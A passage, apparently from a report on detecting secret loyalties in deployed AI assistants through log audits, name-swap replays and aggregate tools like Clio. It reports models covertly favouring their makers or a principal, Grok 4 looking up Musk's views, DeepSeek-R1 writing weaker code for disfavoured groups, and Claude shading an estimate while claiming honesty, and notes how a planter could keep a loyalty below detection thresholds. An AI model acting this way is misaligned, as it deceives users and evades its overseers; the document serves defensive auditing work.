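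### Comparing the principal with a control

The auditor can avoid measuring the judge's false-alarm rate by comparing two counts that have the same rate. The judge checks every conversation twice, once for steering toward the principal's firm and once for steering toward a matched control, a firm similar enough that an honest assistant should treat both alike. If the judge makes the same number of mistakes about each firm, subtracting the control's count from the principal's roughly cancels them, and the difference estimates how many conversations the loyalty affected.

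Drug-safety reviewers reason similarly. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, given the condition's background rate. In a log audit, the control supplies that rate.

The excess has to stand out from chance variation, which statisticians measure in standard deviations. For rare, independent flags, the standard deviation of a count is about its square root. For the difference between two counts, it is the square root of their sum. Over 30 days of all traffic, the calculation goes as follows:

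- 300,000,000 × 0.001 = 300,000 false flags for each firm
- 70 × 30 × 0.80 = 1,680 true flags for the principal's firm
- √(300,000 + 300,000) ≈ 775, the standard deviation of the difference if there were no loyalty
- 1,680 ÷ 775 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations

This is suggestive but weak evidence. A difference that large in the principal's favor would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. The 2.2 is also only an average, and the result would fall below 2 in roughly four months out of ten.

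The auditor does much better by searching only the conversations about purchasing. One day contains 100,000 of them, with about 100 false flags for each firm. They include all 70 steered conversations, so the judge still finds 56. The standard deviation falls to about 14, so the excess is about 4 standard deviations.

| Conversations searched | Excess flags for the principal | One standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations |
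|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 1 day | 56 | 141 | 0.4 |
| All traffic, 30 days | 1,680 | 775 | 2.2 |
| Purchasing only, 1 day | 56 | 14 | 4.0 |
| Purchasing only, 7 days | 392 | 37 | 10.5 |

Narrowing the search to 1% of the traffic improves the result by a factor of 10. Getting the same improvement from all traffic would take 100 days, or a billion conversations. If the auditor has to estimate the chance variation from the observed counts, 156 against 100, the figure for the single day would be slightly lower, about 3.5.

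A better judge also helps, but mainly if it raises fewer false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the 30-day result for all traffic from 2.2 to 6.9 standard deviations. Catching every steered conversation instead of 80% of them would raise it only to 2.7. Auditors can reduce false alarms by having a slower, more careful judge recheck whatever the first one flags, but this works less well if both judges tend to make the same mistakes.

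### Sampling the likeliest conversations more heavily

Searching only purchasing conversations is an extreme form of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws more conversations from those where the behavior seems most likely. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of oversampling for replays. In their example, a uniform sample of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

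In the purchasing stratum, the loyalty appears in 70 of 100,000 conversations, so the sample needed for one detection also shrinks by a factor of 100. A judge that catches 80% of cases needs about 5,350 conversations. Those would yield about 3 true flags and 5 false ones, few enough for a person to read.

To estimate the rate in the whole log, the auditor weights each finding by how many conversations it stands for. Suppose the judge reads all 100,000 purchasing conversations from one day and 100,000 of the other 9.9 million. Each case of steering found in the second group then stands for 99, so finding even one would suggest more steering outside purchasing than inside it, provided the judge found fewer than 99 purchasing cases. If the judge finds none in the second group, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of almost 300 cases a day outside purchasing. Stratified sampling of this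 kind measures the rate much more precisely in the chosen stratum than in the rest of the log.

The choice of stratum can also go wrong in less obvious ways. If the filter that picks out purchasing conversations misses half of the steered ones, the one-day excess falls from 4 standard deviations to 2. The false-alarm rate may also be higher within the stratum, because a judge looking for slanted recommendations may flag an honest supplier comparison more often than a chat about homework. If it wrongly flagged 1% of purchasing conversations, the one-day excess would be only 1.25 standard deviations, and the auditor would need about 10 days of logs to reach 4. In the worst case, all the judge's false alarms would be in purchasing conversations, and narrowing the search would save computing time without making the loyalty easier to detect.

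### Estimating rates too low to count

Some researchers try to estimate rare behavior without waiting for it to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, describes one method. A model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so the researchers measure the probability that a reply to each test prompt shows the behavior. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the worst prompts in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value.

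The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. An auditor who samples from the log can satisfy this, at least for the period the log covers. But the method also works only if risk rises gradually from ordinary prompts to the worst ones, and the pump assistant's loyalty probably doesn't produce that pattern. The probability of steering is 70% when a conversation meets the condition and close to zero otherwise. A random sample of 900 conversations has less than a 1% chance of containing one that meets it, so the ten highest probabilities would probably reflect something other than the loyalty.

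There would be more data for the forecast if the loyalty leaked into similar situations. A leak of up to 2.5%, like the one in Lamerton and Roger's models, might show up as a slight preference in answers to ordinary shopping questions.

Other methods search for the dangerous prompts directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, which finds prompts that cause severe behavior and estimates how likely that behavior is under a stated distribution of prompts. The estimate matters because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure doesn't establish its probability. An auditor who crafts a prompt that makes the assistant praise the principal's firm still doesn't know whether any customer ever writes something like it. RARETRAP's tests on 12 models concerned replies that consume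 excessive resources, which is far easier to measure than favoritism.

### Repeated customers and uneven mistakes

The standard deviations above assume flags are independent, but real traffic comes in clusters. For instance, one company's software may send the assistant the same purchasing template hundreds of times. If the judge misreads the template once, it will probably misread it again. A common correction, which Kaur applies to test prompts, multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are.

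With clusters of 10 and a ρ of 0.1, the variance almost doubles, and the one-day purchasing result falls from 4.0 to 2.9 standard deviations. With clusters of 25, the result falls to 2.1. The auditor can reduce the problem by counting each customer or template only once.

An audit report also has to state what it counts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which listed four harmful cases among 328 prompts, although Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt. Readers can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per reply, even though replies are what users receive. In a log audit, the rate can likewise differ depending on whether the auditor counts conversations, replies or customers.

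Unequal false-alarm rates are more dangerous because extra data doesn't remove them. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.11% of conversations for the principal's firm and 0.10% for the control, perhaps because the principal's name is also a common word. Over 30 days of all traffic, the difference would add 30,000 flags, about 18 times as many as the loyalty produces. The auditor would see what looked like overwhelming evidence of a loyalty even if the assistant had none.

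In one day of purchasing traffic, the same difference would add only 10 flags to the real excess of 56, so the narrower search is safer as well as cheaper. But over a month, the extra flags would add up to 300, which is almost 4 standard deviations, even if the model had no loyalty. Several controls would help the auditor see how much the judge's mistakes vary from firm to firm.

### Testing many principals and topics

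An auditor who already suspects the pump company needs only one comparison. Without a suspect, they might check 25 candidate principals in 20 kinds of traffic, which makes 500 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 25 will look suspicious even if the assistant has no hidden loyalty. Seven or eight of those will reach the 2.2 standard deviations that the real loyalty produced over a month of all traffic.

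The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, each of the 500 tests can have a risk of only 0.01%, so an excess must reach about 3.7 standard deviations to be flagged. Williams and colleagues used the same method for the risk of missing misbehavior, dividing a 5% chance among up to 10 new kinds.

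One day of purchasing traffic would pass the stricter test only slightly more than half the time, because its average result is 4.0. Two days would pass about 95% of the time. With 2,000 candidate principals, the auditor would run 40,000 tests and the threshold would rise to about 4.7, which three days of traffic would usually exceed. The number of candidates is therefore a smaller statistical obstacle than it seems, as long as the list includes the right principal and the right kind of traffic. Running the judge for every candidate may be the bigger obstacle.

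Repeating the audit also adds tests, so making 500 comparisons every day for a year raises the threshold to about 5 standard deviations. Alternatively, the auditor can search one day's records freely, pick the most suspicious pairing of principal and topic, and test only that pairing on records from another day. The threshold for this single test is only about 1.6 standard deviations. The auditor must settle the pairing and the judge's instructions before looking at the new records, or the second test no longer counts as a single test.

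### Bursts around a tender or an election

All these calculations assume that the loyalty appears at a steady rate, but real rates vary. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehavior they tracked, the rate varied more over a single model's life than from one model to the next, although updates to OpenAI's own instructions may explain part of this.

A loyalty could be much less steady. Suppose the assistant steers the same 2,100 officers a month, but all within three days around a large public tender. A random sample from the whole month works as well as before. A sample from one randomly chosen day has a 90% chance of missing every case, however many conversations it contains. If a model favored a candidate only in the last weeks before an election, a clean sample from the previous spring would not show how it behaved during the campaign. The rule of three gives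 an upper bound on the rate only for the period the auditor sampled.

A burst is easier to detect when the auditor looks at the right days. The excess in all traffic would be 6.9 standard deviations over the three days of the tender, compared with 2.2 over the month. But false positives can come in bursts too. If the principal's firm is bidding, more users will ask about it that week, and the judge will have more chances to flag an honest answer by mistake. A rival bidder is therefore a better control than a firm that isn't bidding, which won't show the same rise.

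Trying every window of days would also multiply the number of tests. The auditor can keep that number down by picking windows from a calendar of tenders and elections before looking at the counts.

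## Telling a loyalty from ordinary bias

An assistant may recommend one firm unusually often for reasons that have nothing to do with a loyalty. The principal's firm may make the best pumps, or its name may be familiar from the training text. The business that runs the assistant may also have instructed it to promote that firm. An auditor who has found an excess of favorable replies still has to find out what causes it. A workable search has five steps:

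1. List plausible principals and choose matched controls for each.
2. Have a judge record who gains from each reply.
3. Compare how the model treats the principal and the controls in different contexts.
4. Replay suspicious conversations with the principal's name and a control's name swapped.
5. Give the same conversations to earlier versions of the model.

### Principals and their controls

Auditors can start the list of parties the model might be loyal to with people and organizations that could have influenced the training and those that would gain most from the model's advice. Controls for a pump maker, for example, are fairly easy to find because it has rivals of similar size, price and reputation.

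Some principals have no close equivalent. A model has only one maker, for instance, so an auditor who suspects that it favors its maker can't find a control with the same relationship to it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found a way around this. They had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how favorable it was. Some scandals are worse than others and some models are kinder to everybody, so comparing simple averages would be misleading. Finke and Casper instead split each score into parts:

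score = overall average + model + story + judge + prompt + partiality + chance

A model is partial to its maker if it discusses stories about the maker more favorably than we would predict from how favorable it is in general and how other models discuss the same stories. A log auditor could make a similar comparison by giving conversations about the principal to models from several developers. This would cancel out any slant the models share, which is useful if the slant comes from web pages they all trained on. But it would also hide a loyalty that had spread from one model to the others.

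### Recording who gains

If the auditor tells the judge whom they suspect, the judge may report favoritism everywhere. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI encountered this problem in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names. When the researchers told the judge which group of users each reply was for, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did the same after they switched the groups, though both labels could not be right. Hiding the groups gave better results. The researchers also showed the judge each pair of replies in both orders. A log auditor can similarly replace company names with labels such as "Firm 1" before giving the judge a reply.

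Hiding names also protects against the judge's own preferences. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models at random. On a set of math proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer attributed to Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one attributed to GPT-4o in 26%. An attacker could also have compromised the judge, so the judge should come from an independent source.

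Sometimes the reply doesn't name the actor who gains. In another test by Betley and colleagues, a user with an interesting job at one company had a better-paid but duller offer from another. The user asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sometimes cited a paper on how employees can make their jobs more meaningful. It did so in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summary of the paper also made the new job sound better.

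No single list of papers would look wrong, and a judge looking for praise of Anthropic might find none. The pump assistant could likewise recommend a technical standard that only the principal's firm meets. The judge would have to know the market to catch this, or the auditor would have to track recommended standards as well as recommended firms.

### Comparing contexts

If the assistant favors the firm only because its name is familiar, it should do so whether a purchasing officer or a student is asking. The loyalty in the example appears only when the officer asks. The auditor can therefore compare how often the firm comes first in each context, relative to its controls.

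The contexts have to be narrow. Suppose every purchasing conversation compared four equally good makers. Without the loyalty, each maker would come first in about 25,000 of the day's 100,000 purchasing conversations, and the loyalty would add only about 50 to the principal's total. But among the 100 officers who meet the condition, the principal's firm would come first about 78 times instead of 25. Since the auditor doesn't know the exact condition, they have to try plausible ways of dividing the conversations, such as by order size or by how close the customer is to a decision.

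A difference between contexts can have a cause other than loyalty. For example, officers may ask about heavy industrial pumps, which the firm makes well, while students ask about garden pumps, which it makes badly. Comparing contexts can also miss a loyalty that is active in every context, because that loyalty would look like an ordinary brand preference.

Favoritism can arise from a person's role. In the 5,757 trials of *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company. The results suggest that the models favored the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. In a real company's logs, this could look like a secret loyalty to that executive. The auditor could replay the conversations with a different person as chief executive. Favoritism based on the role should transfer to the new executive, unlike a loyalty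 to one person.

### Swapping the names

The auditor can test whether the principal wins on merit by swapping its name with the control's throughout a stored conversation, so that each name appears next to the other firm's prices and specifications. If the assistant was judging the pumps, first place should move to the control's name. If it stays with the principal's, the name itself is affecting the answer.

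In a similar test on real traffic, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI replayed the first message of stored chats with different user names attached. They illustrated the effect of the name with a message from a public dataset that asked for five simple projects for "ece". ChatGPT suggested electrical and computer engineering projects 95% of the time for a user called Anthony, but about half its answers for a user called Ashley covered early childhood education.

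One pair of replies is weak evidence because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Eloundou and colleagues therefore counted how often a difference matched the stereotype and subtracted how often it went against it. The pump auditor can likewise count the replies that favor the principal and subtract those that favor the control.

A name swap alone can't distinguish a loyalty from an innocent preference for a familiar name. The auditor needs other changes too:

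| Possible cause | After swapping the firms' names | With a student instead of an officer | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pumps | First place moves to the control's name | Little change | Compare the specifications |
| Familiar brand | First place stays with the principal's name | Little change | Try other developers' models |
| Hidden instruction | First place stays with the principal's name | Depends on the instruction | Remove the instruction |
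| Preference for the model's own maker | First place stays with the maker's name | Little change | Tell the model that another company made it |
| Narrow secret loyalty | First place stays with the principal's name | Preference disappears | Try earlier versions |

The check for whether a model favors its maker is based on *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). In its experiments, each model was given a system prompt that identified it either correctly or as a competitor. The models preferred the company that matched their assigned identity. When told they were Kingo, a fictional model, they strongly preferred its fictional maker, Ramp AI. A loyalty that someone had trained into a model would probably stay with the same company regardless of the assigned identity.

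A company's name can be a good reason for a model to change its answer. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. But some replies took the question to be about the company's own prospects, which would make its name relevant, so the researchers tried another question where the company was only tagged at the end of a tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favored Anthropic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google, its maker. In the pump example, the model may know from its training that one firm delivers reliably. That reputation stays with the firm's name when the names in the text are swapped, so the model could have a good reason to keep ranking the principal first.

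A replay may also lack the condition that activated the loyalty. For example, a loyalty that depended on an open tender may have no effect once the tender has closed. If the assistant can search the web again, it will find the firms' real catalogs, which contradict the altered text. Listing a well-known maker next to a pump it doesn't sell may also make the replay look like a test.

The auditor should therefore replay the conversations unchanged first. Suppose the loyalty still works and has an independent 70% chance of firing in each replay. Replaying one day's 70 steered conversations would then produce about 49 steered replies. The number falls because the auditor selected conversations in which the loyalty had already fired. The auditor should compare the swapped replay with these 49 replies, not the original 70. If the unchanged replay produces almost no steering, the condition that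 triggers the loyalty is probably missing, and a clean result from the swapped replay doesn't clear the model.

### Comparing earlier versions

If the favoritism began with a particular version, the auditor can ask what changed in its training. But favoritism can vary a lot between versions for unknown reasons. Finke and Casper measured partiality on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a model treats its maker like any other company. DeepSeek's models scored 0.065 for R1, 0.133 for V3.2 and 0.048 for V4 Pro, in order of release. A sudden rise is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that someone planted a loyalty.

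An earlier version is also useful only if it lacks the loyalty. An attacker who corrupted the training data years ago may have affected every version the deployer still has.

### When the principal is unknown

An auditor who has no suspect can have the judge list every actor who gains from each reply, then count the names. The most frequent names will mostly be popular ones, so a more informative sign is an actor who gains much more often when a decision is at stake than in casual conversation, or much more often from this model than from others given the same prompts.

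Eloundou and colleagues developed an algorithm in which a language model reads small samples of replies from two groups and suggests how the groups differ, such as "uses more technical terminology". The algorithm repeats this many times and keeps the traits that are significantly more common in one group than in the other. For a loyalty audit, the two groups could be replies from the current and previous versions of the assistant. The algorithm might then show that the new version recommends suppliers from one country more often, even if nobody had thought to check that country.

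This method would probably work better for broad loyalties than for narrow ones. Only 70 of the day's 100,000 purchasing conversations contain steering, so a sample of 100 has about a 7% chance of including even one. The principal may also profit through subsidiaries and distributors with different names, so the auditor would need ownership records to see that ten modest gains all went to the same actor. The auditor then has to test any suspect found this way on new records.

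### Looking for unhappy users

Auditors can also use users' reactions to search without a particular loyalty in mind. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Judges read old ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, look for cases where the user's mood worsens, and consider whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change. They then group the problems to find patterns. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

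In one case, a user gave ambiguous instructions for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake only became clear when the user returned to say that all their data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking the user's permission to continue. Asking once would have been harmless, but the repetition annoyed the user.

The method doesn't need a list of failures in advance, which helps when nobody knows what a loyalty looks like. The judges also found known differences between models from conversation text alone, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. More capable models made better judges. On a test set of real and deliberately provoked conversations, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 at finding problems without raising false alarms.

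This search would miss a loyalty that leaves users content. The purchasing officer asked for a comparison and got a clear, polite one with a reasonable winner. They don't know what an honest assistant would have recommended, so they have no reason to be annoyed. If the pumps later disappoint them, they will probably complain to the manufacturer instead of returning to the same conversation.

Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and steering has no effect on it. Searching only those conversations would leave the auditor with 3 or 4 of the day's 70 steered ones, and they would be no more common there than in the full logs. Even if ordinary violations are twice as common in that 5%, about 90% of them are in the other conversations. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed, but these searches also began with a worsening mood. To look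 for loyalties, an auditor could instead begin with conversations in which someone is about to spend money, sign a contract or vote.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

Users spotted the Grok 4 behavior within days of the model's release in July 2025. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, gives a first-hand account in *Grok* (Willison, 2025). He heard about it on July 11 from Jeremy Howard, who had followed a series of posts that began with a user called micah_erfan. Willison bought a subscription and reproduced the behavior on his first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine.

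Grok's displayed steps show that it first noted it had no personal opinions, then searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict and X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". In another user's run, it looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) mentions similar reports about abortion and US immigration.

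Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt, which told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. On July 15, xAI gave much the same explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted in a second post. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

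The public evidence came from individual users' runs, so it couldn't show how common the behavior was. An auditor with the full logs could have searched the stored queries for Musk's name and account and counted the matches by topic and date, using searches for other prominent people's opinions as a control. To test whether Musk's posts changed the answers, the auditor could have replayed the same conversations with those posts removed from the search results. Comparing counts from before and after July 15 would have shown how well the new line worked.

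The difference between "you" and "one" supports xAI's explanation to some extent. A model trained to spread Musk's views would be expected to do so with either wording. But the difference comes from only a handful of runs, and a log audit could have compared thousands of questions with each wording. The behavior was also unusually easy to find because it left search queries behind. If Grok had learned Musk's opinions in training, it could have repeated them without searching.

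### Favoritism in other deployed models

Finke and Casper found that four of the seven companies' models were partial to their makers. The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. The xAI figure corresponds to about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale. The estimates for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero. The judges came from the same seven companies, but a separate check showed no sign that they favored their own makers when scoring.

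One possible cause in Anthropic's case is that its models doubted bad news about Anthropic more often than bad news about other companies. A keyword search found signs of doubt in 22% of their replies about Anthropic stories and 9% of those about other companies. The models may also have behaved differently because they recognized that they were being tested. Finke and Casper suggest basing future experiments on real users' questions, which usage logs already contain.

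A government could also benefit from a model's behavior. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. The US security company gave it 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of the system prompt, which added details irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". The company ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A judge then rated how secure the code was. Its ratings matched a human's on which code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled replies.

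Without any added details in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open-source model. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is 68 of 250 replies, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. This isn't very strong evidence, because it is the result for one of 121 variations. But CrowdStrike also reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

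CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate the groups with negative qualities, so the worse code could be a side effect. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's replies often showed even stronger biases, so a model trained on another model's output may not be a clean baseline for auditing the original.

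Developers also measure political bias, but usually not in a way that would reveal a loyalty. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes its measure. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, it checks for things like one-sided coverage and personal political opinions, and OpenAI found bias in less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses. For an assistant with 10 million conversations a day, 0.01% would be 1,000 conversations, about 14 times as many as the pump assistant steers. Anthropic compares answers to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. This can reveal a general lean to the left or right, but a model could pass and still favor a particular politician.

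### Effect and intent

A secret loyalty is deliberate by definition, but logs mostly show a model's behavior, not whether anyone intended it. Finke and Casper offer three explanations for their results, and their experiments can't tell them apart because each could produce the same replies. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, for example by including its employees' favorable writing about the company in the training data. Or a model may have developed the preference on its own, because protecting its maker helps it achieve other goals.

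Concealment alone does not show intent, because models can hide a bias that nobody planned. Betley and colleagues found this when they asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly insisting that it was being honest.

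A narrow pattern is better evidence of a planted loyalty than a broad one. If the assistant favors one firm only when a real officer is about to buy, and no earlier version did so, an accident is less likely. But CrowdStrike's results suggest that accidental effects can have narrow triggers too. Suppose accidental favoritism is 1,000 times as common as planted loyalties, and a planted loyalty is 50 times as likely to produce the pattern in the log. The odds would still be 20 to 1 in favor of an accident.

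Investigators are more likely to find evidence of intent in the developer's records, such as training examples that reward recommending the firm, or a message from whoever requested those examples. The logs can help investigators decide where to look. If the steering began with one version and affects only pump purchases, they can start with the training data on pumps that the developer added for that version.

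## Summaries that hide individual conversations

To check the assistant's advice to purchasing officers, an auditor has to search conversations about budgets, failed deliveries and commercially sensitive plans. Several AI companies have built aggregate analysis tools, which show people only summaries or counts over many conversations. The best documented is Clio, which Anthropic uses to study what people do with its Claude models. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains how the tool works and includes most of its prompts. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026).

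### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. An analyst can narrow the sample with a screener, a yes-or-no question that Claude answers about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics. The remaining work takes seven steps:

1. Claude extracts facets from each conversation. A facet is a single attribute, such as the language, the number of turns or the user's request. For free-text facets, Claude writes at most two sentences and leaves out personal details and all proper nouns.
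2. An embedding model turns each of these short texts into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the texts into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each text to the nearest cluster center, recalculates the centers and repeats.
4. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
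5. Claude writes a short name and a two-sentence summary for each remaining cluster. It reads 50 texts from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest texts outside it, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart.
6. Claude rates each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.
7. Claude groups the clusters under broader headings, then groups those headings again, until a few dozen remain at the top.

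Analysts can browse the result as a map or a tree and color the clusters by another facet, such as language. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, analyzing a full day of the pump assistant's traffic would cost about $4,900, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Anthropic doesn't disclose its minimum cluster sizes or how many clusters it uses. Tamkin and colleagues explain that knowing the number of clusters could help people work out how much coordinated abuse they could carry out before it formed its own cluster. Someone planting a loyalty could use the same information to decide how rarely it should appear.

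### How accurate the clusters are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, spread evenly over 20 topics. Clio clustered the chats without being told the topics. Claude then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics, which placed 94% of the chats under the right one, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. Part of the drop probably came from Claude's tendency to avoid writing or discussing such material.

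Human reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. If an agent chose a pump supplier as one small step in planning a factory, the summary might omit that choice, and it would then be missing from the data.

The 94% is good evidence that Clio describes common topics correctly. But each topic in the test made up about 5% of the chats, or almost 1,000 chats, while the pump assistant steers only 0.0007% of its conversations. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio isn't useful for identifying rare behavior and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

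### What Clio has found

Anthropic's safety team has used Clio to find misuse that nobody could have recognized from a single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the conversations formed a large cluster, and an investigation showed that the accounts were working together. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter write-up for general readers, dates the discovery of this kind of spam network to late September 2024. Clio also led the team to accounts reselling access to Claude.

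The team used Clio to look for harms nobody had predicted, both before the 2024 US elections and after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. It also compared Clio's ratings of how concerning each cluster was with Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements revealed errors in the classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example, and wrongly flagged combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

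These results are encouraging for loyalty audits, since a loyalty also shows up only as a pattern across conversations. But the spammers sent many similar requests that stood out from ordinary traffic, while the 70 officers send requests that look like those of thousands of other buyers.

Unlike runs by Anthropic's researchers, the safety team's runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the results can be traced to individual accounts, and only a few authorized staff can see them. An auditor with this kind of access could look for suspicious clusters and then open the records behind them. With the research version, the auditor would have only the clusters' names, summaries and counts.

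### The 70 officers in the pipeline

Suppose an auditor runs the research version on 250,000 random conversations from the pump assistant, about the sample size Anthropic used for each outside study in a 2026 pilot. Suppose also that the minimum cluster size is 50, an example value from *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of attacks on Clio.

- 250,000 × 7 per million = 1.75 steered conversations in the sample
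- 50 ÷ 7 per million ≈ 7.1 million conversations to expect 50 steered ones

The sample has a 17% chance of containing no steered conversations. Even a sample of 7.1 million conversations would contain fewer than 50 steered ones almost half the time. For a 95% chance of reaching 50, the auditor would need about 8.9 million conversations, or most of a day's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) announces plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially". If the minimum were 500, the auditor would need about 71 million conversations, or a week's traffic.

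These figures depend on all the steered conversations falling into one cluster, which they almost certainly wouldn't. Clio's standard facets describe what the user asked for. A summary might read "compare four makers of industrial pumps" whether or not the assistant answered honestly, so the embedding model would place honest and steered conversations side by side. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, the figure Tamkin and colleagues use in their cost estimate, the sample's roughly 2,500 purchasing conversations would fill about 25 clusters. One might be about pumps and contain one or two steered conversations, and Claude would accurately summarize it as people comparing pump suppliers.

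A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem, because even a run on a whole year of traffic would only show what officers ask about. It wouldn't show which firm the assistant favors.

The firm's name would also disappear, because Claude leaves proper nouns out of free-text facets and the final check gives a 2 out of 5 to any summary with details that could identify a specific company. A loyalty to a politician would probably be just as hard to find, since the earlier ban on proper nouns covers politicians too. The final check is slightly more lenient with famous people, and one example in its prompt gives a 5 to a summary that mentions questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide clusters about some public figures and organizations.

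The officers may not be in the data, because Anthropic's published research runs exclude business customers, whether they use team or enterprise accounts or the API.

### Asking which supplier won

An auditor can avoid several of these losses by writing a facet such as "Which supplier did the assistant recommend?" The fixed answers would be the principal's firm, three named rivals, another supplier, or no recommendation. According to Anthropic, the tool counts the answers to multiple-choice facets and doesn't cluster them. The 2024 prompts ban proper nouns only in free text, so the firms' names could stay. The facet also describes the assistant's reply, where the steering happens.

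As in the full logs, the loyalty stands out only in a narrow context. Suppose a screener picks out 250,000 purchasing conversations that all compare the same four equally good makers, and 250 of them meet the activation condition. The loyalty then changes the winner in about 131 conversations, which is less than the chance variation of about 217 in the favored maker's expected 62,500 wins.

A second facet could record how close the user is to placing an order, so the auditor can count recommendations separately for people about to buy. The table shows how the result improves as this facet narrows the search, provided the narrower search still includes all 250 conversations that meet the condition.

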